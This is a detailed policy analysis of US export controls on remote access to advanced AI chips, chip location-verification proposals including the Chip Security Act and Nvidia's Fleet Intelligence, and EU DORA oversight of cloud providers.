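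BIS also requires an exporter that ships covered items without a licence to tell the recipient that a later change to restricted use will need BIS's permission, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). This makes it hard for the recipient to plead ignorance. The National Law Review adds that the exporter must tell the recipient to follow BIS's KYC guidance.

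American rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. Morrison Foerster points out that this exemption does not apply here, so an operator cannot escape the rule by putting American chips into a large system made mostly of foreign parts.

**Existing rentals.** A data centre that already supplied covered companies with "significant" computing power must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, to continue. On the wording that Morrison Foerster reports, applying by then is not enough, so whether an operator meets the deadline depends partly on how quickly BIS processes applications. An operator that misses it will "face future export restrictions".

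The legal basis for this deadline is questionable. An operator that has rented the same chips to the same Chinese company since 2024 has not exported anything or changed the chips' use since the rule took effect. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which prohibition the licence would release the operator from, or define "significant", though BIS seems to have the 12 million threshold in mind. The threat of future restrictions suggests that BIS is relying mainly on its control of supplies.

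**Recommender systems.** A data centre needs no licence if covered companies use it only for a "commercial recommender system" and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Online shops use these systems to suggest products, and social media companies use them to choose what each user sees next. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for such ranking, filtering or suggesting. Systems that generate new content do not qualify.

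The exception protects a large and mostly harmless business, but an operator may find it hard to enforce. Recommender systems run on the same chips as chatbots, and companies increasingly build the two with similar methods. A Chinese shopping company could rank products during the day and train a language model at night, and the operator couldn't tell the two apart from the bill. It would have to rely on the customer's word or inspect the customer's work.

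### Extra licences for five countries

Section 744.24 requires a seller to apply for a licence only when it knows about the Chinese customers. In Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a heightened risk of diversion, the rule also requires a licence for the chips themselves, whatever their use, so even a Malaysian-owned data centre with only Malaysian customers needs one. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that BIS will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies.

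Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt in the five countries, as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the products. BIS can presumably reach an American parent more easily if something goes wrong, but the exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, because they can expand in Malaysia more easily than local companies can.

The five-country requirement may be easier to enforce than section 744.24. Officials can review the licence application before the chips arrive and refuse it or attach conditions, without having to prove what a seller knew about somebody else's customers. Elsewhere, BIS depends on sellers and operators to recognise a covered rental and apply for a licence.

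### The 50 percent test and past rentals

Alongside the new control, BIS announced an interpretation of an old one. Section 744.23(a)(3), which dates from the rule of October 2023, requires a licence for chips that are "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or another covered place. BIS now says this phrase covers some renters as well as buyers. Such a company is covered if it is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning it uses more than 50% of the total computing power.

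The two tests can give opposite answers, as these cases show for data centres with H100s.

| Chips in the data centre | Chips rented to covered companies | Older 50 percent test | New 12 million TPP test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,000 to one company | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| 10,000 | 4,900 to one company | No licence | Licence needed |
| 10,000 | 3,000 each to two unrelated companies | Probably no licence | Licence needed |
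| 1,000 | 600 to one company | Licence needed | No licence |

A seller could have met the older test with a simple contract term, such as one requiring operators to keep 51% of their capacity for customers from elsewhere. That term is no longer enough for a data centre with about 1,550 H100s or more, because the remaining 49% would exceed 12 million TPP.

BIS says the 50 percent test explains what the law has meant since 2023. If BIS is right, some operators and their suppliers have been breaking the law for up to three years without knowing it. BIS says companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure", which usually earns a lower penalty. A company that discloses also concedes BIS's interpretation, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable".

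BIS's reading has some merit. If a Singaporean operator builds a data centre for one Chinese company, buys exactly the chips that company asks for and gives it all the capacity for five years, then in ordinary English the chips are for the Chinese company. It would be odd if the parties could avoid the rule just because the operator kept legal ownership of the chips.

The reading becomes harder to defend at 51%. Nothing in the phrase "for an entity" suggests a line at half of the computing power, and exporters could not have guessed one. BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 supported the opposite reading. When BIS issued the rule in 2023, it asked the public how it should deal with Chinese companies' use of IaaS, which implies that it did not think the rule already did so. Its guidance of May 2025 discussed IaaS providers at length and warned about specific military uses. If BIS had believed that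 a Chinese company could not lawfully be a data centre's main customer at all, that guidance would have been the natural place to say so.

Courts can take this history into account. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), judges defer to an agency's interpretation of its own regulation only if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous, and even then they may refuse if the interpretation creates unfair surprise. The Constitution also requires the government to give fair notice before it punishes anyone. BIS would have its strongest case against an operator whose data centre served one Chinese company exclusively, and a much weaker one against an operator that moved gradually from 45% to 55%.

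The investigation of Megaspeed shows why past deals matter. Megaspeed is a Singaporean data-centre company that split off from a Chinese games company and bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's products. In October 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get round the export controls, and that Singapore's police were also investigating. Nvidia replied that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted the chips.

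Even if Nvidia is right about the chips, finding every server in its rack would rule out smuggling but would not show who was using the chips, since they could have been rented out. Most lawyers at the time thought such rentals were legal, so only missing chips would have mattered. Under BIS's present interpretation, investigators would also need to know whether one covered company used more than half of a site's capacity. They would also have to establish who controls Megaspeed now, because it began as part of a Chinese company and a covered company cannot buy the chips at all.

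### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the president, and through him the Commerce Department, control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of "items" (commodities, software and technology) by Americans or foreigners. It also covers certain activities that do not involve moving an item, but only when US persons carry them out in connection with listed purposes such as nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence.

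Renting out computing time does not fit easily into either category. A Thai operator that lets a Chinese company log in sends it no commodity, software or technology, as BIS maintained for years. The operator is not a US person, and the customer may be training a model for civilian use, such as a shopping assistant. A challenger could argue that Congress considered when BIS should control services and left this case off its short list. Congress also passed the Act nine years after BIS published its view on computing services, and did not overrule that view.

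BIS's answer depends on the word "transfer". The chips in the Thai data centre are items, and American law continues to apply to them after export. BIS has long required permission before a foreign owner puts a controlled item to a forbidden use, such as switching a machine tool from making cars to work for a missile program. On this argument, section 744.24 regulates what happens to a chip, and the service matters only as the forbidden use. The argument is reasonable for new exports, because a seller who ships chips to a data centre is clearly exporting an item, and BIS may ask what the item is for. It is less convincing when an operator keeps the same chips in the same building, doing the same kind of calculation, and only changes its customer, and it is weakest when the rental has not changed at all.

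BIS could once have expected help from the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still give weight to an agency's view, particularly one adopted early and held consistently. The emphasis on consistency favours the challengers, because BIS held one view on computing services from 2009 until it reversed its position.

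*Loper Bright* may matter less here than it seems, because the Court based its decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's work from that law's provisions on judicial review. A company that wants a court to strike down section 744.24 would have to show that BIS violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. The second kind of claim rarely succeeds. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected one from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS had put on the Entity List over forced labour, after finding that the statute did not clearly forbid the listing. A criminal defendant would have a better opportunity to challenge the rule, since a court cannot convict anyone without deciding what the law prohibits. But few companies will risk prosecution to test a rule when they can apply for a licence.

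Congress could remove the doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The act would expand BIS's powers to cover foreigners' access to controlled items over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

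As WilmerHale points out, BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill. It apparently thought it needed the power. Challengers will quote BIS's request, which is embarrassing but not decisive, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they already have, and courts are wary of drawing conclusions from bills that failed. The House vote does show that the policy has broad support. If a court struck down the rule, Congress could well restore it, so an operator takes a considerable risk if it plans a ten-year investment around winning in court.

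### Enforcement against foreign operators

A Malaysian operator that ignores the rule breaks American law, but American police cannot search its offices. The Export Control Reform Act allows civil fines of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Collecting a fine is straightforward if the operator has assets in the United States. Otherwise the US government needs a foreign court's help, and a judge in Kuala Lumpur may see nothing wrong with a Malaysian company renting its own machines to a customer it can legally serve under Malaysian law.

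BIS can more easily cut off the operator's supplies. It can put the company on the Entity List or issue a denial order, which forbids others to supply it with goods covered by American export rules. It can also send "is informed" letters under the new rule, telling particular companies that they need a licence for certain items or customers. Once a seller has received such a letter, there can be no dispute about what it knew.

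A denial order can do a company serious harm. The Chinese telecoms company ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to shipping American equipment to Iran, and BIS suspended a denial order on condition that ZTE followed the rules. BIS activated the order in April 2018 after finding that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible. ZTE depended on American chips for its phones and network equipment, and within a month it announced that its main operations had stopped. To get the order lifted, it paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and accepted compliance monitors chosen by the Americans.

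A data-centre operator would suffer more slowly, because its existing chips would keep working. But it would lose access to spare parts, software updates and repairs, since American suppliers are not allowed to service equipment they know is involved in a violation. An operator that expects one large Chinese contract to support it until its hardware wears out might still decide the contract is worth the punishment.

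BIS would also have to find out about the rental. It has no right to inspect a foreign operator's customer files unless the operator or a licence condition grants one. It can compare the KYC records that sellers collect, and it may hear from competitors, former employees or intelligence agencies. Chip sellers are the natural place to start an investigation, because they have American assets and records and now have to show what they asked buyers. A seller that received false answers could give BIS evidence against the operator.

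Host governments can make enforcement much easier or harder. Singapore's police can seize documents that BIS cannot, and they will if they suspect an offence under Singaporean law, such as lying to a supplier about who will use the chips. They have less reason to act when an operator has been honest but has declined to apply for an American licence. BIS plans to weigh each country's cooperation when it reviews licences for the five countries, which gives their governments an incentive to help, at least while their companies want more chips.

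### Chinese customers of data centres in the United States

According to the National Law Review, the rule's text does not cover computing power that a Chinese company rents from a data centre in the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a chip in Virginia has undergone none of these.

BIS may have had practical as well as legal reasons to leave out rentals of chips located in the United States. The government can subpoena an American operator's records, and prosecutors can charge its executives. The chips are also harder for smugglers to reach than chips in Southeast Asia. The government could therefore control such rentals, but at present it has no general rule that does. BIS's stated concerns include cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction, and a model trained in the United States is as useful for either as one trained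 abroad.

The stalled 2024 identity proposal would at least have covered these customers. The Remote Access Security Act would probably let BIS go further, because American export rules already apply to items inside the United States, and the bill concerns foreigners' access to such items wherever they log in from. For now, a Chinese company whose Malaysian provider would need a licence to rent it 800 H100s can rent the same number in the United States from an American provider, unless sanctions or a specific military purpose prevent it. The American provider has no general duty to find out who owns the customer.

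## Location checks built into exported chips

Under the November 2026 rule, BIS relies on sellers and operators to find out who uses the chips and report it honestly. A built-in check of a chip's approximate location would give officials evidence that depends less on the holder's word. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips, mainly to combat smuggling.

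Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment can be a handful of chips or 10,000.

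Physical inspections depend on the holder's cooperation. Huang once said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips at Megaspeed, the Singaporean data-centre company under investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. He later told the senators Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after the company blocked some inspections of shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. BIS put the company on the Entity List on 23 November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

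### How a delay limits distance

The best-known technical check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location.

1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it, and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip replied.
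4. The server works out how far a signal could have travelled in that time.

If a signal covers $v$ kilometres per millisecond and the round trip takes $t$ milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

$$d_{\max} = \frac{v \times t}{2}$$

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a 5-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 200 × 5 / 2 = 500 km of the server.

A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. If he left a computer in Malaysia to receive the challenge and pass it to a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore, a landmark server in Singapore would wait at least 38 milliseconds for the reply through fibre. He also can't prepare the signature in advance, because he doesn't know the random number.

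The real limit is looser than 500 km, because radio and laser signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious official would allow for 750 km. Most chips will be much closer than the limit, because cables take detours and both the network equipment and the chip need time to respond. These delays can make an honest operator's chip fail the test but can't help a distant chip pass.

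How precise the check must be depends on the country. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 km from the nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, so a chip that replies to a server there within 12 milliseconds can't be in China, even if the signal travels at the speed of light in air. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in under 1 millisecond, and the chip might take that long just to produce the signature. With several landmark servers, officials can narrow the chip's location to the area where the circles around the servers overlap, but not to a street address. This is good for privacy, and the check doesn't expose the data that the chip is processing. Satellite navigation would be more precise, but its signals are too weak inside data centres and easy to fake.

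Everything depends on the secret key. If a smuggler extracted it, a cheap computer in Malaysia could sign on behalf of the chip in Shanghai and pass every time. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that according to Nvidia's own documentation its processors already contain a suitable key. (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.)

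The operator also has to connect the chips to a network and let the challenge through its firewall. Some data centres keep sensitive machines off the internet. A smuggler can unplug the chip from the network, and the landmark server then gets no answer, just as it would if the chip were broken or still in its box. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but a missing answer doesn't prove that the chip is in China. The check would still help BIS, which has few inspectors, choose which buildings to visit.

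Companies already make commercial use of the chips' ability to prove their identity, and developers have demonstrated the location check on Nvidia H100s, using servers from Google's cloud. Transformer calls the demonstration successful but does not give its accuracy. An older study, *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2006), offers some guide. It estimated the positions of ordinary internet computers from delays to several landmarks, with a median error of under 100 km in the United States and less in western Europe. Individual errors could be larger, and nobody was trying to disguise the computers' locations. That accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from its neighbour.

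The cost looks small. IAPS estimated that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the world would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Using existing cloud servers, as in the demonstration, could reduce the server cost. For comparison, the *Financial Times* found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China illegally in three months.

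### How the Chip Security Act changed

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the House on 15 May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. As introduced, the bill would have made the Commerce Secretary require location verification on every covered chip within 180 days. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, lists Senator Tom Cotton as the sponsor of the Senate version.

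Two months later a draft substitute, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), doubled the time allowed and let exporters meet the requirement in other ways. The version Huizenga offered in June 2026, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, began with a study. The table compares the 2025 texts with Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| | May 2025 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
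|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable after enactment | Requirement within 180 days | Requirement within one year | Study starts at once, report by day 210, proposed rule by day 270, final rule within one year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify location | Verify location | Show whether the chip has gone illegally to a country of concern |
| Are audits or certificates enough? | Not mentioned | Yes, if Commerce accepts them | Yes, if Commerce accepts them |
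| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory for licence holders | Compulsory for licence holders | Commerce may require reports when a check fails |
| Limit on kill switches | None | Yes | Yes |
| Waiver for competitiveness | None | Yes, after other export rules prove insufficient | Yes, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

The list of acceptable mechanisms matters most. Under the later texts, Commerce could accept periodic audits at the buyer's site, or periodic certificates from an American company that all its chips are accounted for, provided the company keeps continuous and secure control of them. Accepting certificates is a sensible concession for a large American cloud provider, which has little reason to smuggle its own servers out of Malaysia. But the control then depends on the holder again, which location checks were supposed to avoid. The June 2026 text lets Commerce vary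 the mechanism by region and company, so it could accept certificates from a large cloud provider and require electronic checks for an unknown distributor.

Audits are less useful when companies can predict them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections, so a company might know when to expect auditors and could move incriminating equipment first. Rehman has no legal background, but the point is good. A smuggler might even borrow servers to pass an announced count, although auditors who recorded serial numbers would make this harder.

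The duty also became weaker. In March 2026 the bill called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable", according to Rehman. In June this became "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in the Secretary's own report. If the report recommended only audits, Commerce could require only audits. An administration that wanted to sell more chips could therefore do little without breaking the law.

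Some of the changes are improvements. A rule drafted in 180 days might have required a mechanism that nobody had tested on a large scale. The June text also requires Commerce to explain how the checks would work in countries with strict data laws, and to allow a reasonable time to repair a faulty check before anyone has to report it. It applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it between or within foreign countries, so it would apparently not cover older chips that stay with the same owner for the same use.

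The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The sponsors then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. Reports differ on how far they got. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) described the Chip Security Act as already part of the Senate's version in November, while Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) described it as still under consideration.

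In early December, lawmakers were circulating revised wording, and House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions, according to Lau and colleagues. The bill was not yet law when Huang testified. Even if it passed that month, the final rule might not arrive until December 2027. Otherwise, the sponsors would have to start again in the new Congress in January.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

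Nvidia has meanwhile developed its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 as a tool for managing data centres. The customer installs the program, which monitors the chips' health, keeps an inventory and uses cryptography to check for tampering. It also estimates where the chips are, using data from the chips and delays in network messages, according to Tom's Hardware. The program is free and open source, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

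Nvidia first used commercial pressure to spread location checks. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, so companies had some incentive to enrol. Enrolment remained voluntary for everyone else.

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia said the software would let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and promised to continue its own visits to customers' sites.

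A chipmaker can impose such a condition much faster than Congress can, and on foreign companies that American officials can't easily reach. But the customer installs the software, and Nvidia did not automatically receive the location data, at least when Bloomberg reported on it. A customer who has sold some chips to a smuggler could leave those chips out or stop running the program. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what will happen to a neocloud that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

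The requirement also seems to miss the smugglers Grunewald describes, because a shell company that buys servers and disappears is not a neocloud and doesn't need partner status. Nvidia could close this gap by refusing to supply anyone who resells to unverified buyers, but it would have to enforce that through the server makers and distributors who sell most of its chips.

Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips by November 2026, a large trial but a small share of the market. In the year to May 2026, BIS had approved nearly nine times as many Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers alone, although none had shipped by then. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that the software helps to detect smuggling but that "no company alone can stop" it.

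### Backdoors, kill switches and customers' trust

Critics of the bill fear that the US government could one day control chips that report their location to it. A backdoor is a hidden way around a computer's protections. A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing stops a chip from working outside an approved area. After Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's processors in 2025, the company said that its chips contained no backdoors or kill switches and that both were bad ideas.

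The delay-based check needs neither, since the chip answers a message and keeps working wherever it is. But the bill's first text gave the critics some basis for their fear. It directed Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, a phrase that fits a kill switch quite well. Commerce would then have had to require any mechanism it judged appropriate within two years.

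The July 2025 draft deleted the phrase and added a limit, which the June 2026 text keeps. Under that limit, nothing in the bill directs the Secretary to "require any chip security mechanisms that may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The bill also does not direct the Secretary to require a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

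These clauses limit what the bill tells Commerce to do, but they don't ban kill switches. Another clause preserves all of Commerce's other enforcement powers under export law. If those powers already let BIS make a kill switch a condition of a licence, BIS could still do so under the bill. Nvidia could also add one voluntarily. A foreign buyer who wanted a guarantee against kill switches would need an outright ban, and Congress could write one without weakening the location check.

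The security objection applies even without a kill switch. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the required mechanisms could make American chips less secure. Any firmware that accepts messages from outside might contain a mistake that attackers can exploit. The bill would also let Commerce keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, which would be valuable to a spy or saboteur.

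The risk depends on the design. Chips that already prove their identity for commercial reasons need only a small addition to answer a landmark server, whereas a secret channel for controlling them would create a much greater risk. The July 2025 draft did not direct Commerce to require anything that would "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. The June 2026 text uses "meaningfully undermine", which leaves Commerce more room to accept a small risk.

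Industry groups also doubted that the checks would work. In July 2025 they asked Congress for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process". In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, still called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The study in the June 2026 text covers much of what the groups requested in 2025.

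Foster gave *MIT Technology Review* a different account of Nvidia's private view. According to Newsroom America, he said the company's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster is a sponsor of the bill, nobody at Nvidia put this in writing, and the company did not comment. But Nvidia has since made foreign neoclouds install software that estimates location, so it is hard to argue that the basic idea is infeasible. No published test has shown whether such checks can withstand a determined smuggler.

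Nvidia's main commercial worry is that foreign customers will distrust tracked chips and buy from Huawei instead. Supporters reply that Huawei's chips aren't good enough. FDD Action quotes an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on AI policy, that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. If he is right, most buyers will accept a location check rather than give up Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's concern is stronger for governments that want computing power no foreign state can monitor. It will also matter more if Huawei catches up, a case the bill's waiver covers.

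Buyers may even welcome the checks if they speed up deliveries. The June text calls for Commerce to recommend looser export controls for chips with security mechanisms. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence helped his customers get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it". He is only one seller, but his reaction suggests that companies in the region care more about delay than surveillance.

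Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that location checks are useful only while the American government wants to restrict China's access to chips. The January 2026 policy on H200s also creates a practical problem. If BIS licenses chips for a company in Shanghai, it should expect them to reply from Shanghai. A check that can only place a chip within a circle hundreds of kilometres wide won't show whether the company has passed some of them to a military laboratory across the city, so officials would have to rely on audits.

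### The right place but the wrong user

Location checks do nothing about remote rental. Suppose a data centre in Johor has 10,000 H100s, and each one answers a landmark server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds. The chips must be within 200 km of the server if the signal travels at fibre speed, or within 300 km on the cautious assumption that it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, so none of them is in China. A Chinese company could still be using all 10,000 from Beijing without affecting the result, because the server measures only the delay between itself and each chip.

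Investigators have evidence of physical smuggling that a location check might have caught. Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, and that their manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed originally shipping them to a customer in Malaysia. If BIS had expected regular replies from those chips, missing replies could have prompted a visit. But no replies would have been missing if the Malaysian customer had kept the servers and rented them to the same users in Shanghai.

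The first version of the Chip Security Act came closer to addressing this. It would have had Commerce study "workload verification", or ways to check what a chip is computing, but the July 2025 draft dropped that study too. Under the June 2026 text, Commerce would look for mechanisms that reveal whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the bill's actual requirement covers only diversion.

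Better location checks could push Chinese buyers from smuggling towards renting, while the November 2026 rule pushes them from renting towards smuggling. The two controls therefore work better together than either does alone. A reliable inventory would also help BIS apply the rule's thresholds by showing how much computing power each site had. Officials would still need the operator's customer records to find out who was renting it.

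## Direct supervision of cloud providers in the EU, the UK and Australia

American officials influence a foreign data centre mainly through its need for chips, but the EU, the UK and Australia have laws that apply directly to the provider. Under these laws officials can demand a provider's documents, enter its buildings and, in Australia, take control of its computers during an emergency. BIS would like such powers abroad, but legislators granted them to keep banks, hospitals and government offices running when a technology supplier fails or is attacked. A provider could obey all these laws and still rent 10,000 chips to a shell company without ever identifying its owner.

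### How the EU chooses critical providers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025, mostly sets rules for financial firms. It requires banks, insurers and investment firms to test their systems, report serious incidents and keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Regulators can see from the registers which suppliers much of the industry depends on.

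Three EU agencies, for banking, insurance and securities markets, use this information to designate critical third-party providers. They began by collecting the registers, according to the securities agency's announcement, ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then applied four criteria in DORA, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). The agencies consider how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, how important its financial customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. A supplier has six weeks to argue against its designation. Suppliers can also volunteer to be designated.

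The first list, published on 18 November 2025, names 19 companies. According to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, it includes Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as telecoms companies and data-centre operators. One of these operators is Equinix, which mostly rents space, power and cooling to other companies. DORA can therefore cover companies that rent out data-centre space, while Commerce's identity proposal would not have covered them. But DORA can't cover a provider without financial customers, so a cloud company that rents chips only to AI developers is outside its scope regardless of size.

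Each critical provider has one of the three agencies as its lead overseer, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. A single agency oversees Amazon for the whole EU, so Amazon does not have to explain its systems separately to 27 national regulators.

### What the lead overseer can see

The lead overseer can ask for any document it needs, question staff and inspect the provider's premises. It assesses physical security at data centres, how the provider detects and reports incidents, the provider's testing and audits, and how easily customers can move their data elsewhere. Its officials may seal rooms and records during an inspection. They normally give notice before inspecting, but can inspect without notice in an emergency.

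These powers are strongest inside the EU. The overseer can inspect a site outside the EU only if it needs the visit to do its job, the site serves EU financial firms, the provider consents, and the other country's authorities have received notice and not objected. To inspect an Amazon data centre in the US, for example, the overseer would need Amazon's consent, and the US government could block the visit by objecting.

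DORA tries to make up for this by letting EU financial firms use a critical provider from outside the EU only if the provider sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation. For the first 19 companies designated, that period ended in November 2026. The subsidiary gives the overseer a company in the EU to question and penalise, but the provider can still run its services from machines elsewhere, because DORA doesn't require anyone to keep data in the EU.

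The requirement changed little for the largest American cloud providers, since they already sold their services through companies in Ireland and Luxembourg. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. The subsidiary signs the contracts, while engineers at the American parent design the systems and decide how to repair them. An overseer can reasonably ask the subsidiary to explain those decisions, but the people who made them may all work for the parent.

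### Penalties for obstruction

The lead overseer can penalise a provider that refuses to hand over information, blocks an investigation or inspection, or fails to report what it has done about earlier recommendations. The provider first has at least 30 days to comply, according to the copy of DORA on Springlex (2022). After that the overseer must impose a penalty for each day of delay. The daily maximum is 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, and the penalty can run for up to six months. If $T$ is the provider's turnover for a year, the most it can owe is about

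$$0.01 \times \frac{T}{365} \times 182 \approx 0.005\,T$$

or half a percent of annual turnover, which is less than two days' sales. A provider with a turnover of €100 billion would pay up to €2.7 million a day and €500 million in all. DORA refers to the turnover of the provider, so a company might argue that only the designated subsidiary's sales count.

This is probably enough to make a large cloud company hand over documents, since it would gain little by hiding them and its name would also be published if it did. It might not persuade a company to reveal something that could cost it far more than half a percent of its turnover.

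After an investigation, the overseer can recommend changes but cannot order them. It can recommend, for example, that the provider encrypt certain data, install security updates faster or avoid a risky subcontractor outside the EU. The provider has 60 days to say that it will follow the recommendations or explain why it won't. If it gives no answer or a poor one, the overseer publishes that fact. The daily penalty does not apply to a provider that answers all the overseer's questions but ignores its recommendations.

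European supervisors put the remaining pressure on a provider by threatening its sales to banks, whereas BIS threatens an operator's supply of chips. National financial supervisors tell banks about the risks that the overseer found, and banks must take them into account. As a last resort, a supervisor can order a bank to suspend its use of the service, partly or completely, until the provider has dealt with the risk. It can also make the bank end the contract.

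### A bank that runs on one cloud

Suppose a bank in Lisbon keeps its customer records, payments system and mobile app with one American provider. The lead overseer finds that a fault at the provider's headquarters could lock European customers out of their accounts, and recommends that the provider ensure its European systems can run independently. The provider has 60 days to reply, and answers that the work would take years and that the risk is small.

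The overseer considers this explanation inadequate and publishes the refusal. The Portuguese supervisor tells the bank about the finding, and the bank writes a risk assessment and keeps using the cloud. If the supervisor spends two months reviewing that assessment and finds it too weak, it can warn the bank that an order may follow within another 60 days. About six months after the original recommendation, the supervisor could order the bank to stop.

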